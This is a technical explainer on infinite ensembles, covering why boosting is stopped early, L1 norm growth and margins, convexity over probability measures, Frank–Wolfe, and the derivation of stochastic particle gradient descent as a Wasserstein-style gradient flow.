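# Infinite ensembles: optimising a probability measure over network parameters, and when this removes the need for early stopping

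## Finite weighted ensembles and why boosting is stopped early

In machine learning, an ensemble is a predictor that combines the outputs of several other predictors, usually by voting or averaging. Most ensembles have a finite list of members, each with its own weight in the vote. An infinite ensemble distributes the weight over a continuum of possible members, and training adjusts that distribution. *Stochastic Particle Gradient Descent for Infinite Ensembles* (Nitanda and Suzuki, 2017) proposed a method of this kind and claimed that it needs no early stopping, which means ending training before the training loss reaches its minimum. The paper contrasted its method with boosting, the best-known family of methods for building finite ensembles, so the claim is hard to assess without knowing what goes wrong when boosting runs for too long.

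### Votes, weights and margins

Suppose the task is to sort inputs x into two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A base model is one member of the ensemble: a function h_θ, fixed by its parameters θ, that returns a number between −1 and +1. It might be a small neural network, a decision tree, or a decision stump, which compares a single feature with a threshold. (The boosting literature also speaks of base classifiers, weak learners and weak hypotheses.) A finite weighted ensemble adds up n base models,

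F(x) = λ₁h₁(x) + λ₂h₂(x) + … + λₙhₙ(x),

and predicts the sign of F(x). The L1 norm of the weights, ‖λ‖₁ = |λ₁| + … + |λₙ|, is the total amount of voting weight in use.

If no weight is negative and the weights sum to one, F is a convex combination, or weighted average, of the models. The weights then form a probability measure on the list of models. A probability measure distributes a total mass of one over a set, and a finite list is the simplest case. For example, if three models have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, F(x) is the expected output of a model drawn at random with those probabilities. Ruling out negative weights does not restrict the possible ensembles as long as the opposite of every base model is also available, since a negative weight on h is equivalent to a positive weight on −h.

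The margin of an example is its label times the output of this weighted average. With the weights above and a true label of +1, the margin is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.6 if the first two models output +1 and the third outputs −1. A margin lies between −1 and +1, and it is positive exactly when the vote is right. If the weights do not sum to one, dividing by their norm gives the margin yF(x)/‖λ‖₁.

Training needs a number to push down. Counting mistakes is awkward, because the count jumps as the weights change, so boosting methods use a smooth penalty. AdaBoost, the algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, uses the exponential loss exp(−yF(x)), which equals 1 when the vote is tied, 0.37 when yF(x) = 1 and 2.72 when yF(x) = −1. The average of the loss over the m training examples is the empirical risk:

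L(λ) = (1/m) Σᵢ exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ)).

This formula uses F without normalising it, so the loss depends on the overall size of the weights as well as their relative sizes. The dependence on overall size causes most of the trouble.

### Boosting adds weight to one model at a time

λ is a very long vector with one entry for each possible base model, and every entry starts at zero. Coordinate descent lowers a function by changing one entry at a time. *The Rate of Convergence of AdaBoost* (Mukherjee, Rudin and Schapire, 2011) shows that AdaBoost is coordinate descent on the exponential loss.

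1. Give each training example an importance D(i) proportional to exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ)), scaled so that the importances sum to one. Examples that the current vote gets wrong count most.
2. Find the base model whose correlation with the labels, r = Σᵢ D(i)yᵢh(xᵢ), is largest in absolute value. The size of r is the round's edge.
3. Add α = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) to that model's weight.

For models that output only +1 or −1, this α minimises the loss along the chosen coordinate, and the step multiplies the loss by √(1 − r²).

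In a toy case with three training examples and three base models, model A is wrong only on example 1, B only on example 2 and C only on example 3. All three models tie in round 1 with r = 1/3, so we can assume the algorithm picks A.

| After round | Model chosen | Edge | Weight added | Exponential loss | L1 norm | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.35 | −1.00 |
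| 2 | B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.90 | −0.23 |
| 3 | C | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 1.70 | 0.05 |
| 6 | C | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 3.84 | 0.21 |

After round 3 the vote classifies every example correctly, but the loss is still 0.61 and further rounds can reduce it. The algorithm keeps selecting the models in turn, and the weight added per round settles near 0.72, so the norm grows without limit.

### Why the weights keep growing

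Training data are separable when some choice of weights classifies every example correctly. Multiplying all of these weights by a constant c > 1 leaves every prediction and every margin unchanged. However, each yᵢF(xᵢ) is positive and becomes c times larger, so every term of the exponential loss shrinks. In the toy case, equal weights of 1 on the three models give a loss of 0.37 with norm 3. Doubling the weights reduces the loss to 0.14, and weights of 5 reduce it to 0.007 with norm 15. The loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it, so no finite set of weights minimises it.

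A small exponential loss requires a large norm. Each base model outputs a value between −1 and +1, so F(x) cannot exceed ‖λ‖₁, and the loss cannot fall below exp(−‖λ‖₁). Reducing the loss to 0.001 therefore takes a norm of at least 6.9. In the toy case it takes at least 20.7, because the three values of yF(x) average at most a third of the norm. AdaBoost drives the exponential loss towards its lowest possible value, a result Mukherjee and colleagues credit to earlier work. On separable data, this forces the norm to infinity.

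When no weighted vote fits the training data perfectly, the loss may have a minimum at finite weights. For example, if the only base model is right on three examples out of four, the loss is (3e^(−λ) + e^λ)/4, which has its minimum at λ = 0.55. But a finite minimum isn't guaranteed. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that any training set splits into a "finite margin set", on which some finite weights minimise the loss, and a "zero loss set", whose examples don't limit the weights in this way. If the zero loss set isn't empty, increasing some of the weights can keep reducing the training loss.

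### Margin bounds concern weights that sum to one

Early evidence suggested that growing weights were harmless. Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, trained AdaBoost with decision trees on a letter-recognition dataset. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. Five boosted trees made no mistakes on the training set and had a test error of 8.4%. With 1,000 trees, the ensemble had more than two million nodes and its test error fell to 3.1%, so stopping when the training error reached zero would have produced a less accurate classifier.

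Schapire and colleagues explained this by the growth of the margins. With 26 letters instead of two labels, an example's margin is the weight behind the right letter minus the weight behind its strongest rival. At round 5, about 7.7% of the training examples had margins below 0.5, and by round 100 none did. They also proved that, with high probability, the error rate on new data is at most the fraction of training examples with margins below a threshold, plus a term that shrinks with more data and grows as the threshold gets smaller. The number of models in the vote does not appear in the bound. They conceded that the bound is too loose for numerical predictions, so it explains the shape of the error curve but not its height.

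The theorem covers convex combinations, but boosting searches all linear combinations. According to Nitanda and Suzuki, this mismatch is why boosting methods need a way to limit the L1 norm, such as early stopping with small learning rates.

The theorem can still be applied to the final weights after dividing them by their norm, which changes no prediction. But the division doesn't make the margins large, and a small exponential loss is no evidence that they are. In the toy case, giving A and B weight 100 each and C weight 190 makes the loss about 0.000015, but the smallest margin is only 10/390, or 0.026. Equal weights give the best achievable value, 0.33. *Analysis of boosting algorithms using the smooth margin function* (2008) states more generally that an algorithm that merely minimises the exponential loss can end with an arbitrarily bad margin. If AdaBoost tends to find good margins,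 the reason is that it minimises the loss by coordinate descent.

### Small steps follow a path of limited norm

The lopsided weights used a norm of 390 to reach a loss that equal weights reach with a norm of 33. So when we minimise the loss under a fixed limit on the norm, lopsided weights do worse than equal ones. With ‖λ‖₁ held at B, the loss is the average of exp(−B × marginᵢ), and when B is large, the example with the smallest margin dominates that average. Minimising the loss under a large limit then amounts to making the smallest margin as large as possible.

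Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004), in *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier*, showed that boosting approximately solves this budgeted problem, and in some cases solves it exactly, with the budget growing as the rounds go by. Stopping at a given round is then roughly the same as choosing a budget. On separable data, for both the exponential and the logistic loss, the solutions converge to the separating vote with the largest minimum margin. (The logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−yF(x))), is a gentler relative of the exponential that grows only linearly for bad mistakes.)

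The quality of the approximation depends on the step size. In *Boosting with Early Stopping*, Zhang and Yu (2005) proved that if AdaBoost takes steps of at most h, where h is smaller than the best achievable margin γ, the exponential loss after k rounds is at most exp(−kh(γ − h)). This implies that the fraction of examples with margin below any level under γ − h goes to zero as k grows. As h shrinks to zero, the limit becomes the maximum-margin vote. In the toy case, steps of 0.01 would guarantee a smallest margin approaching 0.32 or better.

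Full-sized steps carry no such guarantee. In the toy case they happen to work, because the three models take equal turns, but Telgarsky (2013), in *Margins, Shrinkage, and Boosting*, points to a known dataset on which AdaBoost settles for less than the maximum. Telgarsky describes full steps as overshooting the path of budgeted solutions and proves that scaling them down repairs most of the damage. For the exponential loss and a cautious step of ν times the edge, the smallest margin after enough rounds t is at least

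γ(1 − ν/2) − ln(m)/(tνγ).

The second term decays as t grows, which leaves 95% of the best margin when ν = 0.1. A smaller ν makes that term decay more slowly, so boosting takes longer. Practitioners had already been using a small ν for years because it worked, following Jerome Friedman's advice and calling it shrinkage.

### Why noisy labels make the norm matter

Taking many small steps to reach the maximum margin makes sense only if every training label should be fitted. Suppose that at some input the true label is +1 with probability 3/4. The value of F that minimises the expected exponential loss there is ½ ln 3, or about 0.55, which is small because the label is uncertain. But a finite training set usually has only one example, and so one label, at any given input. If the base models are flexible enough, the ensemble can separate the data, wrong labels included, and minimising the training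 loss then pushes the magnitude of F towards infinity at every training input.

Limiting the norm helps because fitting a wrong label requires a large increase in the norm. Let the inputs be numbers between 0 and 1, and let each base model equal 1 from 0 up to some threshold and 0 beyond it. A single model with threshold 1 and weight 1 gives a vote of +1 everywhere. To fit one wrong label of −1 in the middle, the vote has to drop to −1 just before that point and return to +1 just after it, which takes two more models with weights of +2 and −2. This raises the norm from 1 to 5, so an ensemble whose norm is kept small cannot fit many wrong labels of this kind.

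Zhang and Yu ran an experiment with such base models, training on 100 examples. The probability of a +1 label rose and fell in two triangles between 0 and 1, so even a perfect rule would be wrong a quarter of the time. After 32 rounds of boosting, the fitted curve had roughly the shape of the true one. After 1,024 rounds it looked random, though the training error was still falling. They used the squared error as the loss here, and minimising it does not send the weights to infinity on separable data. The overfitting therefore happened without divergence, because the norm was too large for 100 noisy examples.

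They also bounded how far training loss can fall below true loss. Across all votes with norm up to β, the largest gap is, in expectation, at most proportional to β/√m for the logistic loss and βe^β/√m for the exponential loss. Going from β = 5 to β = 10 doubles the logistic bound and multiplies the exponential one by almost 300. Boosting is consistent, meaning that its true loss approaches the lowest achievable as the data grow, if it stops late enough for the total step size to increase without limit but early enough for the norm to stay under a ceiling. This ceiling can rise at any rate slower than √m for the logistic loss, but must rise more slowly than log m for the exponential loss.

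Stopping too soon costs something as well, and their bound for logistic boosting with small constant steps shows the trade. Compare the boosted vote, stopped when the steps add up to β, with any fixed vote of norm B. The boosted vote's expected true loss is higher by at most

(2C + 1)β/√m + (B + 1)/√m + B/(B + β),

where C depends on how rich the set of base models is. The first term charges for overfitting and the last for unfinished optimisation. For illustration, put C = 1, B = 2 and m = 10,000. The bound is 0.73 at β = 1, falls to 0.46 near β = 6 and is back at 0.72 by β = 20. Zhang and Yu regard the bound as probably far from tight, and nobody should read a stopping time off it. In their experiments, choosing the stopping point by checking it on held-out data was more reliable than following the theoretical schedule, and it stopped later.

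They also found that boosting runs with quite different step sizes behaved alike when the error was plotted against the sum of the steps taken instead of the number of rounds. The number of rounds is therefore a poor guide to overfitting unless the step size is also known. With more data, the best stopping point moves later and the error curve flattens around it, which they suggest is one reason practitioners so often find that boosting does not overfit. This helps reconcile the noisy experiment with the letter-recognition result. Trevor Hastie, who co-wrote the 2004 result, later explained in his slides *Regularization Paths* (2006) that boosting moves towards a maximum-margin classifier, but that a point somewhere along the way is often better than the end.

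### Two uses of the term early stopping

Early stopping in boosting is a way of limiting the L1 norm of the voting weights. One can also impose the limit directly. Zhang and Yu say that early stopping is then unnecessary, because the norm already controls the degree of overfitting, but they saw two drawbacks. Someone still has to choose the limit, which means solving the problem again for each candidate value, and they considered the constrained problem impossible to solve with infinitely many base models. Nitanda and Suzuki's proposal addresses the second drawback, since a probability measure has total mass one however many models it covers.

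In neural network training, early stopping usually means something different. The network has a fixed design, and gradient descent adjusts all its parameters together. The trainer periodically measures the error on a validation set, a batch of examples kept out of training. If that error starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling, the trainer goes back to the parameters from just before the rise. This procedure need not involve voting weights. It limits how far the parameters move towards fitting the particular training sample.

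Boosting and network training are stopped early for similar reasons. *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning* compares the path that training follows on a finite sample with the path it would follow on the whole population, and for boosting the gap between them typically grows in proportion to the L1 norm of the voting weights. The procedure can also be the same, since a held-out set is a good way to decide when to stop either one. Fixing the norm, by making the voting weights always sum to one, prevents an ensemble from overfitting through growth in those weights, but not through its base models' own parameters. If training fits those parameters to noisy labels, the validation error can rise while the norm stays at one.

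## Replacing the list of models with a probability measure

When the weights of a finite ensemble are non-negative and sum to one, its output is an average under a probability measure that puts all its mass on a list of models. An average does not need a list, though. A probability measure μ can also spread its mass over the whole parameter space, for instance as a bell curve over every possible setting of a neuron's weights. The infinite ensemble is the average of the base models under such a measure,

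h_μ(x) = E_μ[h_θ(x)],

and it predicts the sign of h_μ(x). For example, let the inputs be numbers between 0 and 1, and let each base model be a stump that outputs +1 when x exceeds its threshold θ and −1 otherwise. If μ spreads its mass evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a share x of the stumps votes +1 at input x and the rest vote −1. The ensemble's output is then 2x − 1, a straight ramp, whereas any finite number of stumps gives a staircase.

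To train an infinite ensemble, Nitanda and Suzuki look for the measure with the lowest empirical risk on N training examples:

minimise L(μ) = (1/N) Σⱼ l(−yⱼh_μ(xⱼ)) over all probability measures μ.

Here l is an increasing convex function. Choosing l(u) = exp(u) gives the exponential loss of boosting, and l(u) = ln(1 + exp(u)) gives the logistic loss.

Finite ensembles are special cases of this problem. A point mass, or Dirac measure, δ_θ puts all its mass on a single parameter vector θ, so its ensemble is just the base model h_θ. The earlier vote of three models is the measure 0.5δ₁ + 0.3δ₂ + 0.2δ₃, and an equal vote of M models puts mass 1/M on each. The weights need no penalty or budget, because a probability measure is non-negative and sums to one by definition. The quantity yh_μ(x) is therefore the margin itself, and the exponential loss can't fall below exp(−1), or about 0.37. The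 voting weights can no longer grow without bound, but the parameters inside a base model still can. For example, the output of tanh(θx) gets closer to ±1 as θ grows.

### Convex in the measure but not in the parameters

A function is convex if its value at any point between two others is at most the corresponding weighted average of its values at those two. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, so a search that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck at a worse one. Whether a function is convex depends on what "between" means, which is different for parameters and for measures.

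Suppose a network h_θ(x) = tanh(abx) has parameters θ = (a, b) and a single training example, x = 1 with label +1. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both output tanh(1) = 0.76, for an exponential loss of 0.47. Their midpoint, (0, 0), outputs 0 and has a loss of 1. The loss is higher at the midpoint than at either end, so it is not convex in θ. The midpoint of the point masses at these two settings is instead the measure that gives each setting half the mass, and its output is still 0.76 and its loss still 0.47.

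The same holds for any base model. Let a share t of the mass follow a measure ν and the rest follow μ. An expectation is linear in the measure, so

h₍₁₋ₜ₎μ₊ₜν(x) = (1 − t)h_μ(x) + t h_ν(x).

However complicated h_θ is as a function of θ, here it supplies only fixed numbers to be averaged. Since l is convex, the loss of the mixture on each example is at most the same mixture of the two losses. Averaging over the examples gives

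L((1 − t)μ + tν) ≤ (1 − t)L(μ) + tL(ν),

which is convexity in the measure.

The inequality is often strict, in which case mixing models lowers the loss. Suppose that on two training points, both labelled +1, model A outputs (0.9, −0.1) and model B outputs (−0.1, 0.9). Each model misclassifies one point and has a mean exponential loss of (0.407 + 1.105)/2 = 0.756. The equal mixture outputs 0.4 on both points, classifies both correctly and has a loss of 0.670. With three quarters of the mass on A, the loss is 0.691.

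Convexity also yields a test for whether a measure is the best one. Give each base model the score

s_μ(θ) = (1/N) Σⱼ l′(−yⱼh_μ(xⱼ)) yⱼh_θ(xⱼ),

which is its correlation with the labels when the examples that the current ensemble handles worst count most. Moving a small share t of the mass from the current ensemble to model θ lowers the loss by about t times the difference between that model's score and the ensemble's average score. If no model in the whole parameter space scores above the average, μ is a global minimum. With all the mass on A, the scores are 0.128 for A and 0.477 for B, so shifting mass to B helps. At the equal mixture both scores are 0.268, and no reweighting of these two models can do better.

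Training a single model by gradient descent does not apply this test, so it may stop at a θ that no small change improves, even though mixing in a distant model would lower the loss. Nitanda and Suzuki point out that their method has the same weakness if it starts from a point mass, because the measure then remains a point mass.

### What an infinite number of models adds

A finite ensemble can match any infinite ensemble's outputs on the training points. A base model's outputs on the N training points are N numbers, which together give a point in N-dimensional space. An infinite ensemble's outputs are an average of such points, so they lie in the points' convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all. By Carathéodory's theorem, every point in a convex hull in N dimensions is a weighted average of at most N + 1 of the original points. In the plane, for example, any point inside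 a polygon also lies inside a triangle whose corners are corners of the polygon.

For a long but finite list of models, the proof shows how to shorten it. Keeping the N outputs and the total weight unchanged imposes N + 1 linear equations on any change in the weights. If the list has more than N + 1 models, there are more weights than equations, so some non-zero change satisfies them all. We can scale up that change until a weight reaches zero, drop that model, and repeat until at most N + 1 models remain. Bayer and Teichmann, in *The proof of Tchakaloff's Theorem*, show that for general measures, at most N + 1 points, all taken from the set where μ has its mass, reproduce the averages of N functions with positive weights that sum to one. This guarantees that the short list exists, but according to *Efficient and Robust Carathéodory-Steinitz Pruning of Positive Discrete Measures* (2025),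 such results generally give no way to compute it unless the measure already has finite support.

The evenly spread stumps show both the theorem and its limit. At the training points 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the ramp takes the values −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Four stumps with equal votes and thresholds at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give the same three values, and no three stumps could. The ramp and the four stumps can still differ on new inputs. At x = 0.6, the ramp outputs 0.2 and the four stumps output 0.

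By Carathéodory's theorem, N + 1 suitably chosen and weighted models can have exactly the same training margins as any given infinite ensemble. Nitanda and Suzuki argue that infinite ensembles are clearly better than traditional ones at raising these margins, but the advantage is limited to comparisons with shorter lists or lists that a training method has chosen badly.

Away from the training points, a finite ensemble can still come close to the best measure's performance. Nguyen, in *On the Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Neural Networks*, sets out a result of Mei and colleagues for the squared error on the whole population. The best equal vote of M models has an error within K/M of the lowest any measure can achieve, where K bounds the mean squared output of the models under the best measure. When outputs lie between −1 and +1, K is at most 1, so 100 models can get within 0.01.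 The proof is that if M models are drawn at random from the best measure, their vote's extra error is, on average, the variance of a mean of M draws, which is at most K/M. At least one set of M models must do as well as this average. The proof assumes that we already have the best measure, which is what training is supposed to find.

Bach and Chizat (2022) explain in *Gradient descent on infinitely wide neural networks* that training a fixed number M of parameter vectors with equal votes is the same as optimising over measures μ, with the added constraint that μ is an average of M point masses. This constraint makes the problem non-convex, because mixing two different measures of this kind usually produces one with more than M point masses. Removing it leaves a convex loss on a convex set.

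However, the new problem has infinitely many unknowns, which Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* as the trade-off for convexity. Restricting the parameters to a grid makes the number of unknowns finite, but still too large to be practical. If a base model has ten parameters and each can take 100 values, there are 10²⁰ possible models, each with its own weight to set.

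### Bayesian posteriors, random features and wide networks

Bayesian methods also produce a probability measure over parameters and average predictions under it, but they choose the measure by a different criterion. Wild and colleagues write it as minimising

∫ ℓ(θ) dQ(θ) + λD(Q, P)

over measures Q, where ℓ(θ) is the training loss of a single model, P is a reference measure and D penalises departures from P. The standard Bayesian posterior results when ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, P is the prior, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ = 1. The first term averages the losses of the individual models, whereas L(μ) is the loss of their average prediction. In the two-model example, every mixture of A and B has an average loss of 0.756, so the first term gives no credit for the way their errors cancel.

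The two criteria can favour different models. Suppose we add a model C that outputs 0.35 on both points, with a loss of 0.705. C is better than A or B alone but worse than their equal mixture, so the measure that minimises L(μ) puts no mass on C and splits it between A and B. Suppose also that there are 100 training examples, 50 like each of the two points, and that the three models have equal prior weights. With the summed exponential loss as ℓ and λ = 1, the Bayesian-style measure weights each model in proportion to exp(−100 × its mean loss), which puts about 99% of the mass on C. With more data, C's share gets closer to 100%.

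Minka (2002) made this distinction in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, after Bayesian averaging had done worse in a benchmark than other ways of combining models. Minka called Bayesian averaging "soft model selection", meaning that it expresses uncertainty about which single model generated the data. Model combination works by adding functions that no single base model can represent, such as the even vote of A and B.

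Random features keep the problem convex by sampling the models' parameters instead of learning them. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* draws K parameter vectors from a fixed distribution p and fits only their weights, which is a convex problem with K unknowns. With high probability, the true loss of the fitted ensemble exceeds the lowest true loss in a certain class by at most an amount proportional to 1/√m + 1/√K, where m is the number of training examples. That class contains only ensembles whose weight at any θ is at most a constant times p(θ), so it excludes ensembles that concentrate their mass where p is small.

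The paper's experiments compared random stumps with AdaBoost on three datasets, including one of about 32,000 census records. The random method needed more stumps to reach a similar accuracy, but it reached a given error rate between ten and a thousand times faster. The benefits of learning the measure therefore have to justify considerable extra computation.

*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) gives a reason why it might, by comparing two penalties on an infinite collection of neurons. An L2 penalty on the weights, taken relative to a fixed measure, corresponds to random features. It generally excludes even a function made of one neuron, because concentrating all the weight on a point makes the penalty infinite. An L1 penalty allows such concentration, which matters when the target function depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional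 input.

Bach's error bound for the L1 method shrinks like n^(−1/(d+3)), up to constants and logarithms, for n examples with d inputs when nothing is known about the target function. If the target depends on only s directions, the bound shrinks like n^(−1/(s+3)), even though the method does not take those directions as input. With d = 20 and s = 1, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of about 8 million times as much. The L2 method does not adapt in this way. However, Bach's result is for the exact solution of the L1 problem, which may be intractable to find.

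Wide neural networks fit the definition of an infinite ensemble most directly. A network with one hidden layer of M neurons computes, after scaling by 1/M,

(1/M) Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function, wⱼ and bⱼ are the input weights and offset of neuron j, and aⱼ is its output weight. Bach and Chizat treat each neuron, with its output weight included, as one base model with parameters (aⱼ, wⱼ, bⱼ). The network is then an equal vote of M base models, and as M grows it can approach an average under a measure with a continuous density.

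The argument requires that neurons share no parameters, so it does not extend directly to networks with more hidden layers. An ensemble can still use deep networks as base models, as long as each has its own parameters.

Treating the output weight as a parameter also weakens the limit on the norm. If aⱼ can take any value, doubling every aⱼ doubles the network's output while the total mass of the measure stays at one. Nitanda and Suzuki prevent this in their binary examples by passing each base model's output through tanh, which keeps it between −1 and +1.

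### Convex neural networks and the Frank–Wolfe algorithm

The convex view of network training is older than the term infinite ensemble. In *Convex Neural Networks*, Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues (2005) imagined a network that contains every possible hidden neuron, so only the output weights have to be learned. If the loss is convex in the network's output, the training problem is convex in those weights. A penalty of λ times the L1 norm of the weights drives most of them to zero. For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yF(x)), Bengio and colleagues proved that some optimal network has at most n + 1 active neurons for n training examples, in line with Carathéodory's theorem.

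We cannot store infinitely many weights, but we can start with one neuron and add others as needed. The Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which Bach reviews for this setting, does so for a convex problem with a fixed budget. For a probability measure, step t works as follows:

1. Compute the importance l′(−yⱼh_μ(xⱼ)) of each training example under the current ensemble.
2. Search the whole parameter space for the θ with the highest score s_μ(θ).
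3. Replace μ with (1 − ρ)μ + ρδ_θ, where ρ is 2/(t + 1) or whichever share lowers the loss most.

AdaBoost picks its next model in much the same way, but it leaves the other weights unchanged, so the norm grows. Frank–Wolfe shrinks the existing weights so that the total stays at one. In the two-model example, starting from A, the best share for B is one half, and if the algorithm gives B that share, it reaches the optimum in one step. With the fixed schedule it overshoots, and the weight on A goes from 1 to 0, then to 2/3, 1/3, 3/5 and 2/5, approaching 1/2.

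The gap to the lowest achievable loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. For the exponential loss and base models with outputs between −1 and +1, the bound Bach quotes works out at about 22/(t + 1), so roughly 2,200 steps guarantee a gap of at most 0.01. This count doesn't depend on the number of parameters in a base model, even though the search is over an infinite-dimensional space. But each step includes a search of its own.

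Bengio and colleagues used a variant that refits all the output weights after each new neuron. Training ends when the best neuron the search can find has a correlation below λ. At that point no neuron can improve the objective, and training has reached the global minimum, whereas early stopping stops before the minimum.

The guarantee holds only if the search in each round finds the best neuron. For neurons that output the sign of a linear function, this means finding the linear classifier with the smallest weighted number of errors. That problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the number of inputs. For n examples, Bengio and colleagues give an exact method for two inputs that takes about n³ operations, and they cite one for d inputs that takes about nᵈ log n. With 1,000 examples, the first method needs about a billion operations, and the second would need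 more than 10³⁰ for ten inputs.

The problem over measures is convex, but the search for the next neuron is not, and it can remain hard even if a nearly optimal neuron is enough. Bach shows that if the search always gets within a factor κ of the best score, a modified Frank–Wolfe algorithm does at least as well as the best ensemble with a norm budget κ times smaller. For threshold neurons, though, even this approximate search is intractable in general, because it is NP-hard to tell a dataset that some linear classifier fits almost perfectly from one on which every linear classifier does little better than guessing. Bach also looked for convex approximations of the search and found none strong enough to give a provably efficient algorithm.

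A small experiment by Bengio and colleagues compared exact and approximate searches on 100 examples from a two-dimensional dataset shaped like two crescents. The exact search ended with 3 neurons, a penalised training error of 8.09 and a test error of 5.3%. The approximate search, averaged over ten runs, ended with 5.5 neurons, a penalised training error of 17.11 and a test error of 3.68%. When it ran for a long time, its squared error came very close to the exact search's. One toy dataset is weak evidence, but here the exact search had a higher test error despite minimising the training objective better, even with a norm penalty close to the best choice for the exact search.

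Inserting neurons by an approximate search and refitting the output weights did not reliably lead to a good solution, so Bengio and colleagues also adjusted the parameters of the existing neurons by gradient descent. In the convex problem, changing a neuron's parameters from v to v′ transfers the output weight from the neuron at v to the one at v′. Gradient descent does this for every active neuron at once, without searching the whole parameter space. Nitanda and Suzuki's method drops the insertion step and changes the measure only by such transfers.

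## Gradient flow: moving the models instead of reweighting them

We can change a measure on models either by reweighting the models or by keeping their weights fixed and changing their parameters. Suppose half the mass is on a neuron with parameter 1 and half on a neuron with parameter 3. To raise the average parameter from 2 to 2.5, we can shift a quarter of the total mass from the first neuron to the second, or we can move both neurons up by 0.5.

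Boosting and Frank–Wolfe adjust the weights and search for new models to add. Peyré (2025) explains in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* that changing only the weights often preserves convexity, while moving the positions lets the representation adapt but usually makes the problem non-convex. Nitanda and Suzuki's stochastic particle gradient descent (SPGD) moves the positions by following gradients.

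The base models must therefore be differentiable in their parameters. A decision stump's output stays constant as its threshold moves, except for a jump when the threshold passes the input. The gradient with respect to the threshold is zero or undefined, so SPGD cannot train stumps or ordinary decision trees, which boosting can easily train.

### Describing how mass moves

Let φ be a map that sends each parameter vector θ to a new position φ(θ). The push-forward of μ under φ, written φ♯μ, is the measure that results from moving all the mass in this way. The mass it assigns to a region A is whatever mass μ had at the points that φ sends into A:

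(φ♯μ)(A) = μ({θ : φ(θ) ∈ A}).

The average of a function f under the new measure equals the average of f(φ(θ)) under the old one. The total mass stays at one. For example, suppose the stumps' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and φ halves each threshold. The push-forward then spreads the mass evenly from 0 to 0.5 at twice the density. The ensemble's output changes from 2x − 1 to 4x − 1 for x up to 0.5, and equals 1 for x from 0.5 to 1.

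The 2-Wasserstein distance W₂ measures how far the mass has to travel to turn one measure into another. When a map can do the job,

W₂(μ, ν)² = the smallest value of E_μ‖φ(θ) − θ‖² over all maps φ with φ♯μ = ν,

or something smaller if splitting the mass at a point is cheaper. Halving the thresholds moves each one by θ/2, so the mean squared movement is 1/12 and the distance is about 0.29. No other arrangement is cheaper, because on a line the cheapest transport keeps the mass in order. A map must send all the mass at one point to a single destination, so no map can turn one point mass into two. The general definition therefore minimises over transport plans, which may split the mass at a point.

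This distance depends on where the models are. Point masses at θ = 1 and θ = 1.01 are only 0.01 apart, whereas they would be completely different measures if we compared only the weights at each location.

We also need to know how the loss responds when mass moves. The first variation V_μ(θ) gives the effect of adding a little mass at θ. If a small share t of the mass switches from μ to another measure ν, the loss changes by

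t(E_ν[V_μ] − E_μ[V_μ]),

plus an error that is negligible compared with t. For the ensemble loss, V_μ(θ) is the Frank–Wolfe score s_μ(θ) with its sign reversed, so mass is most useful where V_μ is lowest. V_μ itself changes whenever μ does. Adding a constant to V_μ makes no difference, because the total mass is fixed.

Finally, suppose the mass at θ moves continuously, with velocity vₜ(θ) at time t. The measure then obeys the continuity equation,

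∂ₜμₜ + ∇·(μₜvₜ) = 0.

Under this equation, the mass in a region changes only when mass crosses the region's boundary, so mass cannot disappear in one place and reappear in another. On a line where the measure has density ρ, the mass between a and b grows at the rate ρ(a)v(a) − ρ(b)v(b), the inflow at a minus the outflow at b. For measures without a density, the equation means that E_μₜ[f] changes at the rate E_μₜ[∇f(θ)·vₜ(θ)] for every smooth function f that is zero outside a bounded region.

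### From a small displacement to a flow

Nitanda and Suzuki derive the best velocity by moving every model a little and expanding the loss, as Taylor's formula does for an ordinary function. They assume that l and h_θ are twice continuously differentiable and that the derivatives of h_θ with respect to θ are bounded. These conditions hold, for example, when h_θ(x) = tanh(θ·x), the inputs are bounded, and l is either of the usual losses. The derivation has four steps.

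1. Move each θ to θ + ξ(θ), where ξ is a small displacement that can differ from model to model. The new measure is (id + ξ)♯μ, where id is the map that leaves every point in place. Its ensemble outputs E_μ[h_{θ+ξ(θ)}(x)].
2. Expand each base model to first order. The output at x changes by about E_μ[∇_θh_θ(x)·ξ(θ)].
3. Expand the loss. On an example (x, y), it changes by about −l′(−yh_μ(x)) y times the change in output.
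4. Average over the training set S. Writing E_S for that average, we get

L((id + ξ)♯μ) ≈ L(μ) + E_μ[E_S[s_μ(θ, x, y)]·ξ(θ)],

where s_μ(θ, x, y) = −l′(−yh_μ(x)) y ∇_θh_θ(x).

This s_μ has three arguments and is a vector, unlike the scalar score s_μ(θ). Its average over the training set is ∇V_μ(θ), the gradient of the first variation.

The omitted terms are second order in ξ and come from the curvature of l and the curvature of the base models. The contribution from l is never negative when l is convex, but the contribution from the base models can have either sign, which reintroduces the non-convexity of ordinary network training.

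Among all displacements with the same mean squared size, the one that lowers the first-order term most points against E_S[s_μ] everywhere and is proportional to it. The velocity is therefore

v_μ(θ) = −E_S[s_μ(θ, x, y)] = −∇V_μ(θ).

Every model moves downhill on V_μ. Putting ξ = ηv_μ into the expansion changes the loss by about −ηE_μ‖v_μ(θ)‖². As the steps become infinitely small, this becomes an exact rate:

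dL(μₜ)/dt = −E_μₜ‖vₜ(θ)‖².

The loss keeps falling as long as some share of the mass is moving.

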